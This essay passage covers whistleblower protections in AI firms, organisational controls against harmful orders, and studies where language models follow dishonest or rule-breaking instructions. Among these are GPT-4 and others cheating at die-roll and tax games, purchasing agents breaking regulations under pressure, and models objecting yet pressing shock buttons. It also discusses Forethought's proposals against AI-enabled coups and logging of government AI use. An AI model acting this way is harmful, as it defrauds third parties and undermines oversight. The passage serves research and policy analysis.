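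For most people in the AI industry, New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's law. It includes contractors, and LawAI notes that it covers significant harm to even a single person. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* calls California's law the "high-water mark" among the states, which may be true for someone on a safety team who fears a catastrophe.

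### New York's call for tips

On 17 September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, urged people who work on AI to tell her office about dangerous or possibly illegal conduct by AI companies (date from Gurrieri (2026), *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office opened a secure portal for confidential complaints. A public invitation like this may encourage reports from people who didn't know whom to contact or assumed nobody in government was interested.

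It is less clear what the office can do with a tip. According to a summary on Mondaq, the powers it cited include enforcing laws on data security and computer hacking, and a general authority to act against violations of the law. From January 2027 it can also enforce the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents. All of these powers depend on a violation, so if an employee reports a danger that breaks no law, the office may be unable to order the company to do anything.

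In November James announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) says that the unit appears to be the first state team in the country to work only on AI, and that the office was still hiring lawyers for it. The number of tips received since September is not public.

### A danger that breaks no law

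In an invented case, a self-employed tester in California works for an AI company large enough for SB 53 to apply. She finds that its health chatbot sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a common painkiller. From the number of users, she estimates that this will seriously injure about 20 people a year. Her contact at the company tells her to leave the finding out of her report. In this case, selling the chatbot is legal and no rule requires the company to record the test.

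SB 53 doesn't protect her, for several independent reasons. She isn't an employee, and bad medical advice isn't one of the law's three kinds of catastrophic risk. The expected injuries are also too few, and they would happen in separate incidents. California's general whistleblower law doesn't protect her either, because it covers only employees who report violations.

If she worked in New York, the state's general law would probably protect her, although she would normally be expected to try to tell her employer first. In the EU she would count as a protected person, but would have to connect the danger to a breach of the AI Act. The proposed federal law would probably cover both her and the danger. She wouldn't receive an SEC-style reward under any of these laws, because those rewards are a share of a penalty and there would be no penalty.

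Her confidentiality agreement is another risk. A 2016 federal law lets people give trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of the law. If she sends the test results to an official in California, the company could argue that she had no right to disclose them.

Suppose that she thinks only about whether a report is worth its cost. She reports if

**aG > qR**

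Here a is the chance that the report leads someone to fix the chatbot, and G is what the fix is worth to her. As before, R is the punishment and q is the chance of receiving it. She earns $60,000 a year from the company and thinks she has a 50% chance of losing that income, so qR is $30,000. If she puts a at 5%, she reports only when the fix is worth more than $600,000 to her.

| Change | a | q | Reports if the fix is worth more than |
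|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.5 | $600,000 |
| A law halves the risk of retaliation | 0.05 | 0.25 | $300,000 |
| An office exists that usually acts on such reports | 0.5 | 0.5 | $60,000 |

With these figures, an office that can act has a far larger effect than protection from retaliation, but the laws may be weakest in providing such an office. LawAI writes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, even if the report is protected. The law may also lower q by less than half, because retaliation against a freelancer is hard to prove.

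The tester has two options that carry less risk than taking the results to an outsider, though neither is certain to stop the injuries. She can put the finding in writing to a second person at the company, which would make it harder for anyone to claim later that they hadn't known. She can also refuse to sign a report that omits the finding.

### Secrets and false reports

The case for broad whistleblower protection is that insiders are often the only people who can see a danger in time, and they shouldn't need a lawyer to tell them whether a new kind of harm is already illegal. AI companies and governments both have reasonable objections to this.

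Trade secrets are the easiest concern to deal with. Telling a regulator about a company's training methods does the company little harm compared with telling a rival, so a law can protect reports to the authorities without protecting public disclosures. SB 53 does this, and it also exempts the reports from California's public records law and directs officials to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. The drawback is that the law doesn't protect employees who take their concerns elsewhere after the authorities ignore them. The EU's conditional right to go public handles that problem better, though it requires more judgement from the employee.

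Some whistleblowers' reports about AI contain dangerous information. An employee who wants to prove that a model helps people make a biological weapon may attach the conversation in which it did so. An office that invites such reports needs secure storage and staff who can recognise dangerous material. LawAI says that California's agencies need access to this kind of expertise.

Classified work leaves the staff closest to the disputed military contracts with fewer safe ways to report concerns than people who work on a chatbot. An engineer with a security clearance who believes that a military customer is misusing a model can't lawfully send the details to a state Attorney General, because there may be nobody there cleared to read them. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a company's contract with a federal agency. She can still report to inspectors general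 and Congress, but they may be slow or may accept the government's view of what is lawful. Manning and Winner gave outsiders classified material, and both went to prison.

Any open reporting channel will receive some false reports. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid awards to 47 people. Many of the other tips may have been true but trivial, or too vague to pursue, but someone still had to read them. If 40 people did this work, the middle of the range of 30 to 50 that Beri and Baker cite, each would have had about 625 tips a year, or two to three every working day.

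Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how many succeed. A company that expects a penalty whether or not it obeys the rules has little reason to obey them. If investigators reject nearly all false tips, honest companies have little to fear, though they still have to pay lawyers to answer investigators' questions. The quality of the office that receives tips therefore matters more than how easily people can contact it.

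A whistleblower's bad motive is weak evidence that the report is false. At least a third of the 30 whistleblowers had a grudge, and their reports still exposed wrongdoing. SB 53 and the proposed federal law both use a standard of reasonable belief, which depends on what the person knew rather than why they spoke. This standard protects an engineer who makes an honest mistake, but not one who invents a danger.

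Employers also worry that someone who expects to be fired for poor work will file a safety report first and then claim retaliation. California's burden of proof makes this more tempting, because once she shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company needs clear evidence of another reason. A company that recorded her poor work before the report should have that evidence, but one that kept no records may have to keep her for longer or pay her to leave.

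## Designing controls that make refusal easier

Employees usually report a danger after an objection has failed, and often after the harm has begun. Organisations can also arrange work to make harmful instructions easier to refuse before anyone carries them out. Most of the suitable controls are ones auditors have long used to prevent theft and bribery, and researchers have tested several for that purpose. But a bribed official does harm for an outsider's money, while an employee who follows a harmful instruction is obeying a superior. In the decision rule (comply if B + qR > M + pS), bribery experiments vary B and p but leave out R, the penalty for refusing, because nobody in them can fire the participant.

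### Written orders and named sign-off

An organisation could let staff wait to act on a sensitive instruction until a manager has written down exactly what to do and signed it. The manager could not later deny giving the instruction, so some managers would drop it rather than sign. A written order would have settled the dispute over what South Korea's president told his general on the night of martial law. The employee would also learn more about the task from a written instruction, which can raise h, her estimate of the chance that it causes harm.

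No experiment appears to have tested written orders. A written order may make managers less willing to give a harmful instruction, because it incriminates them. But it may also make staff more willing to obey, because an employee can produce the order in court, which lowers pS for her.

Managers can also get what they want without giving an order, for example by setting sales targets like those at Wells Fargo. A rule about written orders would have done little there unless it also required whoever set a target to explain in writing how staff could meet it honestly.

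Named sign-off means that work can't go ahead until a particular person approves it. This raises p for that person and gives them something specific to refuse. But when Allan McDonald refused to sign for Challenger's launch, his superior signed instead. A refusal to sign stops the work only if managers can't get the signature from somebody else. Requiring more signatures may not help, because each signer can assume that another has checked. The accountability experiments suggest that it also matters who will read the approval and what that reader wants.

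In 2012 five researchers reported that people filled in tax and insurance forms more honestly if they signed a statement of honesty at the top rather than the bottom. The idea was popular for several years, and governments spent time and effort putting it into practice. The five later tested it again with two other researchers. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) ran six studies with 5,794 people and found no effect. One of the six repeated the first of the original experiments with 1,235 people instead of 101.

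They also re-examined the original data from an insurance company's customers. Before anyone signed, the average mileage of the two groups' cars differed by about 15,000 miles, which would be very unlikely if the company had assigned customers at random. The journal retracted the 2012 paper (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, 2021). *Clusterfake*, a post on Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, reports that the insurance study contained fabricated data.

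Kristal and colleagues tested only the position of the signature, so their results don't show that honesty pledges are useless. But moving a signature box doesn't change anyone's pay, punishment or chance of getting caught, so it could work only by making people feel worse about lying, which would raise M. Organisations should be especially sceptical of a control that costs nothing and changes no term in the decision rule except M.

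### A second person's approval

Many organisations require two people to approve a risky decision, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. The reasoning is that if each of two officials would agree to a corrupt deal 25% of the time, and they decide independently, both would agree only about 6% of the time.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with 192 participants in Munich. In each of ten rounds, a participant playing a briber could offer an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, or accept it and then decide whether to return the favour. Returning the favour gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and took 24 from the public. Either other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders stood in for the public.

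Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. If the two officials in a pair disagreed, they saw each other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they disagreed even after that, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto the deal.

| Who decided | What each official received | Corrupt deals completed |
|---|---|---|
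| One official | The whole tripled bribe | 25% |
| Two officials | The whole tripled bribe | 47% |
| Two officials | Half of the tripled bribe | 42% |

Corruption rose even though one honest official could have stopped it. An official could have earned more in the current round by keeping the bribe and doing nothing for the briber, but the bribes would probably have stopped. Pairs seem to have been better than individuals at seeing that they would earn more over time by keeping their side of the bargain. In their messages, arguments about profit displaced concern for others.

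Unlike a well-chosen second approver, the officials in Schikora's pairs both profited from the bribe, stayed together for all ten rounds, and answered to no one else. An approver from another department who gained nothing from the deal might have behaved differently. But two managers who share a bonus target are in much the same position as those pairs, and many organisations choose such people to check each other.

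In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) instead required two people on the briber's side to agree. The requirement had no effect when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

A second person can also make refusal easier, as fellow teachers who rebelled did in Milgram's experiments. A second approver may give a hesitant colleague support in refusing or an excuse to comply, depending on what the approver wants. An organisation could make support more likely by choosing an approver who has a different boss and no stake in the result, and by letting either person's first refusal stop the work before one can persuade the other to continue.

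### Separation of duties and staff rotation

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. In an accounts office, for example, the clerk who adds a new supplier can't also pay it. A principal who wants something harmful done then has to persuade several people, any of whom may have a high M.

If four people each have a 20% chance of refusing, and decide independently, there is a 59% chance that at least one will refuse. But dividing a task can hide its purpose. If each person sees only a fragment and their chance of refusing falls to 5%, the chance that at least one will refuse falls to 19%. An organisation that wants people to be able to stop a harmful project should therefore divide the authority to act but tell everyone involved what the project is for. The crowd workers on Project Maven had separate duties but did not know the project's purpose.

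Staff rotation moves people to new posts at regular intervals so that they don't build up favours with the people they deal with. In 1998 the German federal government ordered it for posts at risk of corruption. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested the idea with another bribery game. A firm could send an official up to nine "talers", worth about three pfennigs each, and the official received three times the amount sent. The official then chose between an honest option, which paid each player 36 talers, and a harmful one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of 16 other participants. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned.

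In the rotation sessions, 54 people played 30 rounds, with firms and officials matched anew each round. Abbink compared them with 18 pairs from an earlier experiment who stayed together throughout. Rotation reduced the average bribe from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of harmful decisions from 43.3% to 14.3%. Firms offered less, and officials who took a bribe were less likely to return the favour. Firms and officials could not count on meeting again, so a favour was less likely to earn a later reward, which lowers B in the decision rule.

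Later experiments on staff rotation broadly agree. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when they faced strangers. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

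Real offices can't rotate staff as often as Abbink's computer did, and he did not model the cost of retraining them. Rotation may also be less effective against harmful instructions than against bribes, because even a new boss can punish a refusal. It could still help where bad practice has become normal, since a newcomer may notice what everyone else has stopped seeing. But it may also remove the only person who knows a system's faults. Managers can also use rotation to get rid of an objector without calling it punishment, so a fixed schedule that they can't change for individuals is safer.

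### Outside audit

The best field evidence on any of these controls comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), a study of 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. The usual chance of a government audit was about 4%. Olken chose some villages at random and told them, before construction began, that auditors would definitely come. The auditors then came and read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

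To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate how much material the builders had used. His team also surveyed local prices and asked villagers what wages they had received, then used this information to estimate what each road had cost. The gap between that estimate and what the village claimed to have spent averaged about 24% across the study. The promise of an audit reduced the gap by about eight percentage points.

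Making an audit 25 times as likely reduced the missing money by less than a third, and almost 20% of the money was still missing in the audited villages. One reason may be that S was small. Prosecutions were rare, and the auditors mostly found faults in procedure rather than proof of theft. Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some switched to a kind of favouritism that auditors were less likely to punish.

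Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor the officials. In some villages he distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money, and in others he added anonymous comment forms. On average, neither had a clear effect on missing money. The comment forms reduced it only when schools handed them out instead of the village government, which could give them to its own supporters. An employer's internal hotline may have a similar problem if the managers whom staff want to report control who is told about it.

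Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the same data in *Monitoring Corruption* and argued that the audits had discouraged villagers from taking part. The table shows the average share of money missing, counting only invitations that schools distributed.

| | No promised audit | Promised audit |
|---|---|---|
| No invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations, some with comment forms | 21.2% | 20.1% |

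The two controls worked about equally well, but using both was no better than using one. Villagers who expected an audit were less likely to attend meetings or raise problems, perhaps because they thought the auditors would deal with them. The reanalysis came after the results were known and relies on fairly small groups of villages, so it is less reliable than the main finding about audits. If it is right, an AI company that hires an outside auditor should make a special effort to show staff that it still needs to hear from them.

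People also seem to bribe less when they expect to be exposed. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a monitor was present who could report and punish it.

### A protected right to decline work

A right to decline lets an employee refuse a task without losing pay, promotion or the job. It lowers q and R, the terms that the bribery experiments leave out. American law gives federal employees a narrow version of this right by protecting those who refuse to break the law. A broader version would also cover lawful work that the employee thinks is seriously wrong.

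The broader right has been tried in medicine. Italian law has let health workers opt out of abortions since 1978, and roughly two thirds of the country's gynaecologists do so. Some may have reasons other than conscience, such as avoiding work that does little for their careers. Still, many people evidently use a right to refuse when refusing does them little harm.

A right to refuse protects the employee's conscience but may do nothing to protect the people the work will injure, because the manager can give the task to a colleague who doesn't object. Google needed the skills of the nine engineers who refused to build an air gap, but a refusal would hardly affect a company with plenty of willing replacements.

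An organisation could count how many people refuse each task. If three people decline the same one, for example, work on it could stop until someone outside the project has reviewed it. Managers may still hold a refusal against an employee when deciding promotions, and she may never be able to prove it. Publishing how people who declined work fared later, without naming them, would make such retaliation easier to detect.

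### Approval without the power to say no

Many organisations that use AI rely on a person to approve what the software recommends. That person can stop a wrong recommendation only if they have the time to examine it, the information to recognise the error, and the authority to reject it. The officers who used Lavender said they lacked the time. A benefits official may have enough time but see only a risk score, without the reasons for it. In the nH Predict case, staff allegedly lacked the authority.

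A shortage of time, information or freedom to reject can make the other two almost useless. Suppose an approver has time to open half of the files, the files she opens reveal half of their errors, and she feels free to reject half of the wrong recommendations she finds. She will stop only one wrong recommendation in eight. If her employer gives her time to open every file but changes nothing else, she will still stop only one in four.

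An agency can calculate in advance whether the people approving cases will have time to examine them. Robodebt's automated system could start about 20,000 cases a week. If each case takes ten minutes, someone working 35 hours a week can examine 210, so checking them all would take about 95 people. Five people could examine only about 5% of the cases, and could keep up only by approving the rest without examining them.

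A purely formal approval can be worse than none, because the approver may become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over. Engineers may also put less effort into making the software accurate if they think someone will catch its mistakes.

An organisation can test an approval step by comparing how often approvers reject a recommendation with how often the software is wrong. If the software is wrong 10% of the time and approvers reject 0.5% of its recommendations, they are missing at least 95% of the errors. The organisation can also add recommendations it knows are wrong to the queue, as airports project images of weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners. Poor results don't always mean that approvers are careless, because they may have learned that their rejections aren't appreciated.

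### Changing a model's restrictions

The same controls can apply to AI itself. Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed many of them because it fears that leaders could use advanced AI to seize power. That danger is far more extreme than a wrongful benefit debt, but in both cases someone must be able to stop an improper instruction.

Developers usually train a model to refuse some requests and may add filters, but anyone with enough access can remove the filters or retrain the model. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends that companies allow access to an unrestricted model only through a system that logs its use, or only with several people's permission. It also recommends giving different teams control of different stages of development and having more than one person review all the code. These rules should bind even senior executives, who could otherwise demand access.

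This amounts to separation of duties with a second approver, so Schikora's results are a reason to choose the approvers carefully. Two executives who both want a government contract may talk each other into removing a safeguard. At least one required approver should have nothing to gain from the contract, and neither should that person's boss.

Companies can also take a digital fingerprint of a finished model, a short code calculated from the numbers that determine how it behaves. The fingerprint changes if someone secretly retrains the model, but not if they switch off a filter outside it. Research is harder to control, because researchers routinely retrain models and any of these versions could lack the original restrictions. A committee can't approve every experiment, and Forethought says more research is needed on how to handle this.

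### Seeing how a government uses AI

A supplier may know little about how a customer uses its model after delivery. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, so the supplier keeps no copy of what users ask or what the model answers. Anthropic was in a similar position with the Pentagon.

Even a supplier that could see customers' requests might not recognise a violation. A comment on *mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend*, an online discussion of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, argues that mass surveillance could look like ordinary data analysis. A request to match two lists of addresses might come from a census office or from someone tracking protesters. A pattern of surveillance might become visible across thousands of requests, but only to someone who has kept them.

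A supplier that wants customers to follow its limits on use has to arrange checks before it signs a contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) says that company red lines matter only if enforceable technical and contractual safeguards support them. A contract could, for example, require the government to keep full records and let an inspector with a security clearance examine them, without sending anything back to the supplier.

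Forethought would give most of this work to other branches of government. It wants agencies to log all their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records, which officials can't legally destroy at will. Software would flag suspicious activity to a congressional committee or to a court like the secret one that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI in national security.

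Full logs could give auditors much better evidence than they had in Indonesia, where officials could produce receipts for sand that never reached the road. But reviewing the logs would take a lot of work, even with software to flag suspicious requests. If an agency makes a million requests a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, reviewers will have 1,000 false alarms to check each day. They too could end up approving everything because they have no time to look.

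Military AI needs limits on how it is used, as well as records of that use. Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorise the use of autonomous weapons, restricting where the weapons can operate, and capping how much autonomous force one person can command. It also proposes writing prohibitions into the models.

### Secrecy, speed and democratic control

Officials have reasonable objections to these proposals. A complete log of what an intelligence agency has asked its AI would be valuable to foreign spies, and every extra reviewer is another person who might leak it. Secrecy also weakens the audit, because Indonesian officials feared being embarrassed in front of their neighbours, and nobody can read classified findings aloud at a public meeting. A committee of Congress can still cut an agency's budget or summon its head to a private hearing, so S need not be zero.

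Waiting for approval is a serious problem only for some uses of AI. A crew defending a ship against missiles can't wait for a second signature, but removing a model's restrictions or starting a new surveillance programme is rarely so urgent. An agency could approve fast-moving uses in advance and review the records afterwards, while requiring permission each time for slower decisions that affect many people. Forethought accepts that some of its rules could slow the adoption of AI and says it prefers those that reduce capability only slightly. It has also warned that a power-seeking leader can more easily remove rules that are too cautious, presumably because other people will welcome their removal.

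One democratic objection to these controls is that voters elect a government to carry out its policies, and every control gives someone else a chance to block them. The objection is strongest against Forethought's suggestion that contracts should let companies veto particularly dangerous uses, because nobody elected the companies. It is much weaker against courts and legislatures, which are supposed to restrain the executive. An employee with a right to decline can withhold only her own labour, so the government can still ask someone else.

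But a legislature may choose not to investigate. Members of the president's party have less reason than the opposition to expose an abuse, so a system that sends every alarm to one committee could fail whenever the same party controls the presidency and the legislature. Sending alarms to senior members of both parties would help.

### An automated debt system with and without controls

In a hypothetical case, a minister tells a benefits agency to switch on software that compares tax and benefit records and sends debt notices. The agency's lawyers think the calculation is unlawful. The manager who runs the payment system has heard rumours of their view but hasn't seen their advice.

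In arbitrary units, her reward B for going ahead is 1, and the punishment R for refusing is 10, which she would face with probability q of 0.6. If she were certain that the notices would wrong people, her moral objection to sending them would be 8. She puts the chance h that they would at 0.3, so M is 2.4. She also sees a 5% chance of a punishment S of 10 for complying, which adds 0.5. She switches the system on because her reasons to go ahead total 7 (1 + 0.6 × 10) and her reasons to refuse total 2.9 (2.4 + 0.5).

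The agency now requires any such order to be in writing, with all the legal advice attached. After reading the advice, she raises h to 0.8. But she can also blame the order if things go wrong, so S falls to 5. The agency then adds a protected right to decline, which halves q.

| Controls | B + qR | M + pS | The manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7 | 0.3 × 8 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.9 | Complies |
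| Written order | 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7 | 0.8 × 8 + 0.05 × 5 = 6.65 | Complies |
| Written order and right to decline | 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 | 0.8 × 8 + 0.05 × 5 = 6.65 | Refuses |

Her refusal doesn't protect anyone yet, because the minister's office asks her deputy, who cares less about the people who would receive the notices. He gives harm that is certain to happen a moral weight of 2 rather than 8, so M + pS is only 1.85 and he complies.

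A third control is an outside audit that will definitely check the debts within three months and publish the results. This raises his p from 0.05 to 0.5, so M + pS becomes 4.1, slightly more than 4, and he refuses too. Slightly different numbers would reverse the result, but the example shows why a right to decline works better alongside a control that also affects people with weaker scruples.

The minister's office could still get around all three controls by finding a lawyer who says the scheme is lawful and attaching only that opinion to the order. Robodebt's second legal advice served a similar purpose. If h falls back to 0.3, M + pS is 3.1 for the deputy, and he switches the system on. The rule about written orders therefore has to cover earlier advice and drafts, and somebody outside the minister's control has to check that nothing is missing.

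The audit could also fail if the auditors only check whether the agency followed its own procedure. They would do better to choose some debts at random and recalculate them from people's payslips. If one debt in five is wrong, a sample of 20 has about a 99% chance of including at least one incorrect debt.

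## When an AI system carries out the instruction

The benefits manager and her deputy in the invented debt case could hold up the notices because the agency needed a person to switch the system on. If an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) ran the payments, the minister's office could give it the order directly. A protected right to decline would make no difference, because a program has no job to lose. Whether the agent sent the notices would depend on how its developers had trained it and what other instructions it had received.

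Replacing the person with an AI system could lead to more harm, because people may ask a machine to do something they would hesitate to do themselves, and the machine may be less likely than a person to refuse.

### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested both possibilities. In the first, 597 Americans each saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported. Honest reports would earn them 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

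| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No program | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the program which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The second experiment had 801 participants, and those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, whichever method the researchers offered, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment.

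Someone deciding whether to give a dishonest instruction weighs the reward B against the moral loss M and the expected punishment pS. Here the most anyone could gain by cheating was 25 cents with every method, and nobody faced a penalty, so the differences in honesty should come mainly from M. A participant who writes rules has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the die shows a one. A participant who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell it out, and can tell herself that she only asked for money.

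She may still know what the program will do. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group how a program trained on each set of examples would behave, the most common answers were correct. Vagueness seems to help people mainly by sparing them from stating the lie. In the M = hm version of the rule, h (the person's estimate of the chance of harm) hardly changes, but m (how bad the harm would feel if it were certain) falls. Managers at Wells Fargo who set sales targets without telling anyone to open false accounts were in a similar position.

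Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points among people who wrote explicit rules. The researchers hadn't expected this. Perhaps writing a rule in advance feels less like lying than misreporting a roll that is on the screen.

The 15% who appeared honest is close to the 14% that random choices would have produced, since only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. But random choices would also have put only about 14% of people at the profit end. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent, which is at least a quarter of everyone who used it. The main results held when the researchers changed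 the labels on the dial and when they compared the totals reported.

### People and models given the same request

To compare human and machine agents, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write two sets of instructions in ordinary English, one for a person and one for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them. The writers didn't ask the chatbot for significantly more cheating than the person (p = 0.12). The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

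Almost all agents, human and machine, followed requests for honesty. When the person instructing them wanted them to cheat fully, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In a later run with four models, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%. The gap remained when people received instructions written for a machine and the machine received instructions written for people.

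The human agents had only a small financial reason to comply. They could earn five cents for each report that matched what the principal wanted, and the researchers paid them for only one of their four sets of instructions, chosen at random. Someone who reported honestly instead of cheating fully therefore gave up roughly ten cents on average. A clerk whose job depended on complying might do so far more often, so the gap between people and machines could be much smaller at work.

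The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax-reporting game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income. A 35% tax on declared income went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity that most of them supported. The table shows what agents declared when their principals wanted complete honesty and when they wanted them to declare nothing.

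| Request | Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete honesty | Human | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| Complete honesty | Machine | 94% | 4% | 1% |
| Full cheating | Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Full cheating | Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

In this game, people and machines were equally likely to refuse outright by declaring all the income when asked to declare none. Otherwise, machines did almost exactly what the principal wanted, while many people did only part of the harm by declaring some of the income. Some of those people may have been looking for a compromise. Others may have misunderstood, since 10% of people also declared only part when the request was honest. The column also groups people who declared nearly all the income with people who declared almost none.

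Principals here asked for slightly more cheating from machines, which they wanted to declare 82.9% of income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents. Even without that difference, cheaper delegation could increase the total harm. Suppose a company gives 1,000 instructions a year, of which 20 ask for fraud. At the rates in the die-roll game, people would carry out about 8 of the 20 and GPT-4 about 19. If machines are so cheap that the company gives 10,000 instructions with the same share of fraud, GPT-4 would carry out about 186 fraudulent ones. Köbis and colleagues note that machines may leave more evidence than human agents do, which would raise the principal's chance of being caught.

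Customers may reward developers whose models comply. In another study, people who could choose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. But after participants in the die-roll and tax studies had tried both kinds of delegation, 74% said they would rather do such a task themselves next time. Letting people do so might prevent some of the cheating.

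### Written prohibitions

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding one of three warnings to the instructions: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting the die roll was dishonest, or a flat prohibition on misreporting it. They placed each warning either at the end of the user's message or in the system prompt, which contains the background instructions that a company gives a model.

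The flat prohibition in the user's message worked best. GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the six combinations, but cheating remained the most common response for the three newer models with five of the six. Warnings in the user's message worked better in the tax game, except with Llama.

The most effective warning was a prohibition in the user's message against the specific kind of cheating, but it is the least practical. A user who wants to cheat won't add one, and a company that adds it for her has to foresee each kind of cheating. General appeals to good values are easier to write but had less effect.

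The percentages show that a model can answer obviously dangerous questions cautiously and still help with everyday fraud. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and their developers have since released more capable ones, so current models may comply at different rates.

### Newer models under workplace pressure

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 newer models as purchasing assistants at an imaginary company. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the other two were Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. None was among the strongest models of 2026.

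The assistant had to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges and keep costs down. Its system prompt described a state regulation requiring large purchases to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The researchers ran each version of the request 25 times.

When the prompt stated the regulation as a command and didn't mention a fine, 10 of the 12 models followed it every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash followed the regulation in 34% of trials and Gemma 4 in 48%. Five other models didn't change, and the drops in the remaining five were small enough to be due to chance. When the prompt described a large fine and a likely audit, Gemini 3 Flash went back to 100%.

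Because the fine equalled the money saved by breaking the rule and an audit was unlikely, a company would profit on average from breaking it. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents may have begun to see lateness as something they could pay for. Once the prompt supplied figures for B and pS, the output of these two models depended on those terms of the decision rule, as though M were no longer in it.

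Workplace pressure had a broader effect. Many models followed the regulation less often when a manager gave permission to ignore it, when board policy was to cut costs, or when employees applied pressure. Under the most effective of nine kinds of employee pressure, with a loosely worded regulation and weak enforcement, no model followed it in more than 9% of trials.

The researchers also tested an instruction in the system prompt to obey all laws whatever the user asked. Averaged over the nine kinds of pressure, it raised the share of trials in which models followed the regulation by 7 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model. News that another company had paid a fine also raised that share, from 8% to 92% for Grok in one version. A company can't assume that one sentence in a prompt will protect it, and would have to test the model it plans to use.

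Across all the wordings and fines, the models followed the regulation in 43.5% to 89.5% of trials. These overall rates make the models look worse than they were, because one of the three wordings said that using a certified supplier wasn't mandatory, and another only stated that the regulation existed. An assistant that chose the cheaper supplier under those wordings had not clearly broken a rule. The researchers didn't give purchasing clerks the same test, so it is unknown whether people would have resisted the pressure better.

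The violations were easy to find, because in 96% of about 6,700 cases the model's stated reasons mentioned the regulation that its recommendation broke. An auditor may therefore find some kinds of misconduct more easily when an AI system does the work, since a clerk who breaks a rule to please his manager has good reason not to write that down. A neutral request to check the answer often led the model to a correct recommendation.

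### Milgram's experiment with models

Another experiment in 2026 put 11 open-weight models in the role of the teacher in Milgram's obedience experiments, over 2,640 trials. The experimenter's and learner's words came from fixed scripts, and the model chose whether to press each of 12 buttons for increasingly strong shocks.

All of the 11 models except Kimi K2.5 pressed the last button at least once. The average across all models and conditions was about 30% of trials, roughly half the rate in the best-known version of Milgram's experiment. But MiniMax M2.5 pressed it in one trial out of 240, while two of the smaller models pressed it nearly every time under most conditions.

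Some models wrote objections and then pressed the button anyway, much as Milgram's participants protested but continued. A model's objections therefore do not reliably predict what it will do. Even a refusal has no effect unless the software around the model recognises it and halts the task.

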